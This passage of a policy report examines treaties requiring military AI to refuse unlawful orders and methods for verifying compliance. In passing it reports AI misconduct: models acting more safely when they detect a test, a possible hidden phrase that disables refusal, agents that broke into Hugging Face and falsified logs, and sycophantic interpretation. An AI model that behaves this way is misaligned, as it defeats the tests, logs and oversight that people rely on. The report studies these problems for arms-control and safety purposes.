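2. It finds the provision at stake and works through plausible readings of it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares that with the level of legal risk the treaty accepts.
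5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

Fully analyzing every action would be slow and expensive, so agents could save that analysis for doubtful cases or reuse other agents' reasoning from similar cases.

The treaty's effect would depend heavily on the accepted level of risk that an order is unlawful. A low level produces many false refusals. A government that secretly raised the level in its own agents would weaken the treaty without changing its text.

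The AI agent has a duty to refuse only in a loose sense, because the treaty binds the states. The agent treats the treaty's text as a limit on what it may do. It checks whether an action is lawful, without considering whether breaking the law would be worth the penalty.

The agent is also the first to interpret the treaty. It could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or special rules that the parties write for it. The paper recommends leaving final authority with independent human experts, for good reason. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so two rivals' agents might interpret the same sentence in opposite ways, each favoring its own government. An agent's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary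 international law and then reach their answers without using it. The paper suggests that the parties test the agents on many cases until everyone accepts the answers, however the agents reach them. An arbitral body could settle later disputes, but it would almost certainly be too slow to rule on a strike due in five minutes.

The parties must also decide which agents the treaty covers. It could cover only the agents a state uses in certain fields, all the agents the state deploys, or every agent operating from its territory. The paper concentrates on the narrowest option and acknowledges a loophole: a ministry whose agents refuse a job could send it to another department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover.

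In a war, a government could also get around the treaty by giving an unlawful strike to a contractor, an ally, or its own soldiers, or by using a weapon without AI. The treaty might still be useful, because a state that relies on people for its unlawful strikes loses the speed and unquestioning obedience that made unrestricted AI attractive.

In the two-state game, treaty-following agents would lower the temptation payoff and make each side more confident that the other will refuse. That confidence depends on being able to confirm that the rival's agents run on the agreed text, which the paper acknowledges is a new verification problem. The paper also considers today's agents too brittle for direct use. Its scheme is for new treaties about AI and leaves existing ones, such as the Geneva Conventions, to later work, although the paper expects that such agents could help military systems follow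 the law of war.

### What states have promised so far

International commitments on military AI mostly concern how people should control machines, and no published declaration calls for machines that refuse unlawful orders.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is a non-binding list of good practices, such as legal reviews, testing, and senior officials' oversight of the riskiest uses. The listed practice closest to refusal is to include safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These safeguards protect against malfunction, which would not include a system bombing a hospital on command. Neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

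The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, have produced similar documents. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states supported a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration at the 2026 summit in Spain. All three texts are about responsible use and human responsibility.

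In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have made similar statements. Stokes (2025), an Asia specialist at the think tank CNAS, urged Trump and Xi to bring in the other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify the promise. But the promise would not stop a person from ordering an unlawful launch, or a machine from carrying out the order.

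The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. This allowed a few states to block negotiations on new law in 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for doing so.

The next review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for a negotiated instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported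 that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference instead told its expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cited The Guardian in reporting that Russia had led the opposition and that the United States had hesitated to commit to a binding protocol.

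The conference president said the work would clarify which autonomous weapons states can ban and which they can only regulate. A ban on certain weapons differs from a duty to refuse certain orders, but the two overlap a little. Earlier drafts from the expert group mentioned mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. A requirement that weapons deactivate whenever they detect a protected target would be a limited duty to refuse.

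The United States and China agreed to a dialogue about AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting by or in November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

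The channel could have dealt with something like the Hugging Face break-in. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says he thinks a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

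In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it involves no enforcement or verification. Neither government's announcement mentions machines that refuse orders.

A promise of human control may make refusal harder to agree on, because refusal lets a machine block a person's decision. An official who wanted to avoid a legal check could argue that such a check breaks the promise. A system that warns the commander or sends the order back for a second look would keep the legal check and leave a person in control, so it is probably the easiest kind of refusal for rival states to accept.

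### What China says it wants

China publicly favours human control of weapons. In March 2026 its defence ministry objected to giving algorithms the power to decide life and death, according to Mail.ru. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for restricting its access to technology.

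China's support for new law on autonomous weapons is limited. Human Rights Watch's 2021 list of states calling for such law includes China "on use only", which would leave it free to develop and build the weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China described the weapons that concerned it as having several features, including that nobody can switch them off once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain China. Antena 3 reported that in November 2026 China was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, while Russia resisted. None of these positions covers whether a Chinese system should refuse an unlawful order from a Chinese officer.

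Experts from both countries have gone further than their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented two sets of proposals, one American and one Chinese.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the term for different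 degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The article also reports doubts about the hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023.

These proposals limit what a machine may start without a person, but a person could still order the attack. Even so, Jiang's list would be a sensible starting point for a pact on refusal. Both countries want their nuclear command systems left alone, and a short list of forbidden targets is easier for software to apply than the rule on proportionality.

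### Would Beijing cheat?

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg think any such agreement would harm the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American law generally makes Washington keep its treaties, they write, while the Chinese Communist Party can make sure that nobody in China complies. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements as precedents. They add that China is behind in AI and gains from anything that slows the leader.

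Their argument is about limits on AI in general, and part of it does not apply to refusal. A pact on refusal would not cap computing power or the size of models, so it would not slow the leader down. The reward for cheating is also smaller. A state that cheats on a cap gets a stronger AI, while one that cheats on refusal avoids false refusals and can carry out unlawful orders, which seem to bring little military gain in a long war.

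The United States would not automatically comply with a pact requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Bush administration approved its interrogation methods after the United States had ratified the Convention against Torture. Unless Congress wrote the pact into law, a president could probably evade it too.

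Morrow's research supports Dodge and Hochberg better than their own examples do, because he found that ratifying treaties improved the conduct of democracies and did little to improve that of autocracies. But he also found that each side's conduct tends to follow the other's, so an autocracy that cares little about its treaty commitments may still be restrained by how its enemy might respond.

The historical precedents are mixed. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond, so better information would not have saved the treaty. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which put inspectors at its bases, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. Years later,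 after the inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of breaking that treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about China's compliance comes mainly from trade. China's record on security agreements is uneven. It rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, made under a convention it had ratified. American officials accused it of breaking a 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial gain, although security firms had seen such hacking decline for a time. But it has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. This record is a poor basis for trusting a promise that nobody can check, though it doesn't establish that China always cheats.

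Dodge and Hochberg's most serious objection is that effective verification is almost impossible, because the same model can do civilian and military work with no visible change (according to a note, Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage). For refusal, the worry is that a state could show inspectors one model and use another in war.

The harm from undetected cheating depends on what the law-abiding state would have done without a treaty. If it would have built systems that can refuse unlawful orders anyway, because of its own law or the support it hopes to keep, a rival's cheating leaves it no worse armed than it would have been without the treaty. It could still lose by relying on the treaty, for example by neglecting its defences against unrestricted systems. If it agreed to refusal only because its rival did, it would receive the lowest payoff in the game, 1, until it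 discovered the cheating.

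## How could a state check that a rival's AI refuses?

A rival could show inspectors an AI that refuses unlawful orders and field one that obeys them. Arms negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when the United States feared that the Soviet Union would hide banned missiles inside the canisters of permitted ones. The two countries solved it with a neutron detector. Refusal is much harder to verify because no instrument can detect it from outside.

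### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviets planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25s. Because the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, American negotiators argued that the canister might contain an SS-20 instead.

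FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. A missile with three warheads gives off a different pattern of fast neutrons from a missile with one. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both types at Soviet bases while their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, the inspectors took readings outside each canister and compared them with the 1989 measurements. If the figures differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

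This gave away little, because the inspectors measured only the outside, while their hosts watched. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) lists that balance as one reason the INF inspections worked. The American laboratory that designed the detectors reports that inspectors later used them under the START and New START treaties (Sandia Lab News).

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this case with AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Trained experts could check a neutron count against an objective standard, but no comparable measurement exists for a model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. A model that can refuse orders and an unrestricted copy of it can be the same size, run on the same chips and use about the same power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*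 (2025) describes a similar problem with data centres. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them.

### What a test can miss

A technician can replace a weapon's AI model in minutes, whereas converting a one-warhead missile to carry three takes a factory. *The GPT Dilemma* therefore predicts that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, even with the weapon in front of them.

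Tests also cover only a sample of possible orders. If a system refuses all 300 unlawful test orders, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that it would carry out no more than about 1 per cent of such orders. This holds only if the test orders resemble those given in a real war. The test would also miss a secret phrase that switches refusal off, because no inspector would type it by chance.

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Studies reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) link recognising a test with refusing more often. *SayDo* (2026) found signs of this in models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent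 of the others. The pattern was not systematic, though. In one task a model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test, guessed that the testers wanted the job done anyway, and did it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

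An AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test can mislead an honest government about its own systems. A dishonest government could train in this behaviour deliberately, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

### Testing a rival's model under agreed conditions

The tester wants to keep its questions secret so that nobody can train the model on them, and the owner wants to keep the model secret. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report a test that kept both secret. They believe it is the first such test of a company's proprietary model. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the operator cannot read it.

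1. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. Both sides compare the hash with the software they agreed on.
3. The owner uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions.
4. Each side approves the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden if the hidden parts can use only functions that cannot send data out.
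5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

The pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had processed before. In a military version, the tester would write both lawful and unlawful orders and learn how many of each the system refused.

The model would stay hidden, but its answers could help an enemy. If a system refuses every strike within 200 metres of a school, an opposing commander who knows this can park rocket launchers beside schools. Releasing only the total number of refusals would help, but a tester could still work out the threshold by repeating the test with slightly different distances. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends measuring how much information repeated questioning reveals before states agree to any monitoring of AI. A state may also refuse the test for fear of revealing its model's other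 abilities. *The GPT Dilemma* gives the example of a model that can detect the movements of mobile nuclear launchers.

The technology works between organisations that trust each other, and rival armies do not. Its guarantee fails if the chip maker and the computer's operator collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model and the cloud, ran the services that verified the signed report, and kept some of its code closed to inspection. The protected chips came from two American companies, Intel and Nvidia. China would be unlikely to load a targeting model onto them, and the United States would be just as wary of Chinese chips.

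### Proof that the deployed model is the tested one

Once a model has passed a test, both sides can keep its hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model when it starts up and ties every output to that hash, the model's standing instructions and the input. A verifier who finds a different hash knows that the owner has changed the model. The hash reveals nothing about the model's contents, so this method exposes fewer secrets than a test does. Changes in the hash could still show how often an army updates its systems.

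The owner has to cooperate, however, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that the infrastructure for managing the signing keys does not yet exist for AI. Without that cooperation, a verifier could question the model and look for unexpected answers. When a provider secretly answered one request in ten with another model, the method in *API-TAIL* (2026) detected the substitution with 200 questions between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models and the questions. This method could help at a test site, but a verifier could not use it to question an enemy drone in flight.

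Proof matters most inside the weapon, where it is hardest to obtain. *AttestLLM* (2025) presents a prototype for models that run on a device instead of in a data centre. A protected part of the chip looks for a hidden watermark in the model and resets the device if the watermark is missing. This protects a software company against the device's user, but under an arms agreement the state under inspection would control both the device and the software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls similar protections for military drones "still quite speculative", and asks how a rival could check that they were installed correctly without learning too much about the rest of the system.

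Even a perfect hash would not prove that the model controls the weapon. Engineers could leave the approved model running and send the weapon orders that bypass it. Every update would also produce a new hash and require a new test, so an army that changes its software every week to keep up with enemy jamming would have to accept weekly tests or go unchecked.

### Logs opened after an incident

A record of the order could help settle whether a strike on a hospital was an accident or a deliberate violation, which each side has to know for reciprocity to work.

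Two rivals could each deposit a hash of every day's log with a neutral body. After an incident, the accused state would open only the entries for that strike, and anyone could confirm that nobody had rewritten them. Computing services already use related techniques. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports a prototype test in which the requests that left a protected AI service matched the declarations the service had shown its user. That prototype runs in a data centre, and adapting it to a weapon that may crash or explode would take much more work.

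A deposited hash proves that nobody changed the log later, but the log may have been false when the system wrote it. VOA, citing Reuters, says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A state could also carry out its unlawful strikes with weapons that keep no log.

Opening even one log entry to a rival could reveal which sensor found the target, how quickly the order moved and whether an informant was involved. States would probably be much more willing to open entries after a war than during it, when the other side is deciding whether to retaliate.

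### Inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes between periodic inspections, continuous monitoring of certain sites, and challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice if it suspects a violation, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could compare the hash of the software on randomly chosen drones with the hash of the approved version. If a rival had removed the legal check from 5 per cent of its drones, inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one by examining 20 drones, and a 95 per cent chance by examining 60. The rival could still replace the software after the inspectors left.

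Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This probably applies more to data centres than to weapons, because an inspector who can read a drone's software can also learn how it navigates and resists jamming. So inspectors would need a trusted way to read only the software's hash.

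People who know the system are another source of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three use technology: security features in AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the human methods to be ready soonest, and they think the technical ones could be evaded until research advances substantially.

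Baker and colleagues' scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Removing refusals from a finished model would probably take far less computing and only a few engineers, so fewer people would be able to report it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

Nuclear inspections suggest that inspectors checking whether a rival's AI refuses unlawful orders could miss a second model that the rival never declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty. But an earlier system, designed mainly to watch declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections. An undeclared model would be harder to find than a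 uranium plant, which is large and needs rare material, because a model fits on a storage drive.

### Judging from conduct in war

A state can also watch what its rival strikes. This requires no cooperation and exposes no new secrets, since the evidence comes from satellites, wreckage and witnesses. States can already do this, but only after people have died.

A rival's conduct in war may reveal little about whether its AI refuses unlawful orders, because that conduct also depends on how many such orders its commanders give. Suppose one army's commanders give 100 unlawful orders and its AI stops 80, while another army's commanders give 20 and its AI stops none. Each army carries out 20 unlawful strikes, so an observer counting strikes cannot tell which army's AI refuses. The difference matters to a treaty partner because the second army's commanders could start giving more unlawful orders,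 and its AI would not stop them.

The cause of a single strike can be just as unclear. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 168 people by Iran's count, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation in which Military Times blamed old data in the Pentagon's Maven system, which still listed the site as a military compound. The building had been a school for more than a decade. An Iranian observer would have found it hard to tell a strike based on old data from a deliberate attack on a school.

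### How much checking past agreements had

Wan and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to examine 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight: outsiders can inspect, states report on themselves without anyone checking, states can only raise concerns with one another, or there is no oversight. The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States made 17 new agreements with inspections in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

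Rivals have done most of the inspecting themselves, although Wan and colleagues describe the top level as inspection by an independent body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 inspection arrangements across 31 agreements in the same database. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements among several states, the parties did the inspecting in 53 per cent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. Institutions handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenging a suspected violation, but only about a fifth of all arrangements. A Chinese-American pact on refusal would therefore probably start with each side inspecting the other, and an outside institution would be most useful when one accused the other of cheating.

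Treaties on dangerous weapons do not always include strict checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access. The 1991 START treaty scored 58.69 and the INF Treaty 53.74, but the Biological Weapons Convention only 18.82. The paper attributes such gaps more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. All three studies came out of a two-day research event, and the scores depend on weights the team chose, so small differences between treaties mean little.

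Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Agreements without inspectors can still restrain armies. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas had no inspectors, yet Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other's troops. A pact requiring AI to refuse unlawful orders would need more verification, because a missing legal check is much harder to notice than a gas attack.

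### Agreements that need little checking

States can also reduce risk by sharing information, even without limiting their weapons. Such steps, called confidence-building measures, helped Cold War rivals avoid misreading each other. States could publish their policies on AI refusal, agree on tests for it, or set up incident hotlines.

A state could publish a policy listing the orders its AI will not carry out, such as attacks on hospitals or on people who have surrendered. The policy would not prove anything about the software, but other governments could quote it when a strike violates it. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states could act without waiting for the major powers, as they did with the treaty against cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. A policy on refusal that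 the major powers ignored would likewise mostly affect the states that supported it.

Shared test standards would define what counts as a refusal and which orders a system must decline. Each state would run the tests on its own models and could lie about the results. The standards would still be useful because neither side could later inspect the other without them. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI changes too fast for such a long process, so he proposes short rounds of joint testing.

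A hotline lets a government explain an accident before the other side retaliates. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, noted that the channel had no start date and that nobody had said which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A caller can lie about such an attack, so the hotline would be more useful if the caller could support the explanation with a sealed log.

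The most recent Chinese-American understanding is even weaker, and neither side can check it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks.

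### How much checking would be enough?

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government was willing to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

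If a state would adopt refusal only because its rival does, it needs strong evidence that the rival complies, and no available method provides that evidence. Baker argues that weak checking makes cheating more tempting and gives each side a reason to cheat before the other does. He assumes that both sides do better by abandoning restraint when they distrust each other.

A state that already gains from refusing, through allied support or fewer accidental unlawful strikes, needs less confidence that its rival's AI will refuse too. In the two-state game with the smaller temptation payoff, a bonus of 0.5 for refusing lowers the confidence it needs from two-thirds to one-third. With a bonus above 1, it needs no verification to choose refusal. Published policies, a hotline and close attention to the rival's conduct would then be enough for most weapons. The state should still plan its defences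 as though the rival's systems refuse nothing.

Nuclear forces are an exception, because a single undetected violation could be catastrophic. Even there, the rival's motives matter as well as inspections. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from the time of the INF Treaty, argued that the Soviets would comply mainly because they had almost no motive to cheat. It warned that inspections that found nothing might even increase suspicion, because Washington could conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence.

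A state that gains when its AI refuses unlawful orders has more reason to let its allies and its own parliament check its systems than to demand access to a rival's, because allies and voters can reward refusal only if they believe the systems refuse. The double-blind method is much closer to ready for use between friendly governments than between rivals, since friendly governments are more likely to trust the same chips and accept the same test questions. An ally could test a targeting model before sharing intelligence with the state that owns it, and a parliamentary committee could test the model before approving the money to buy it.
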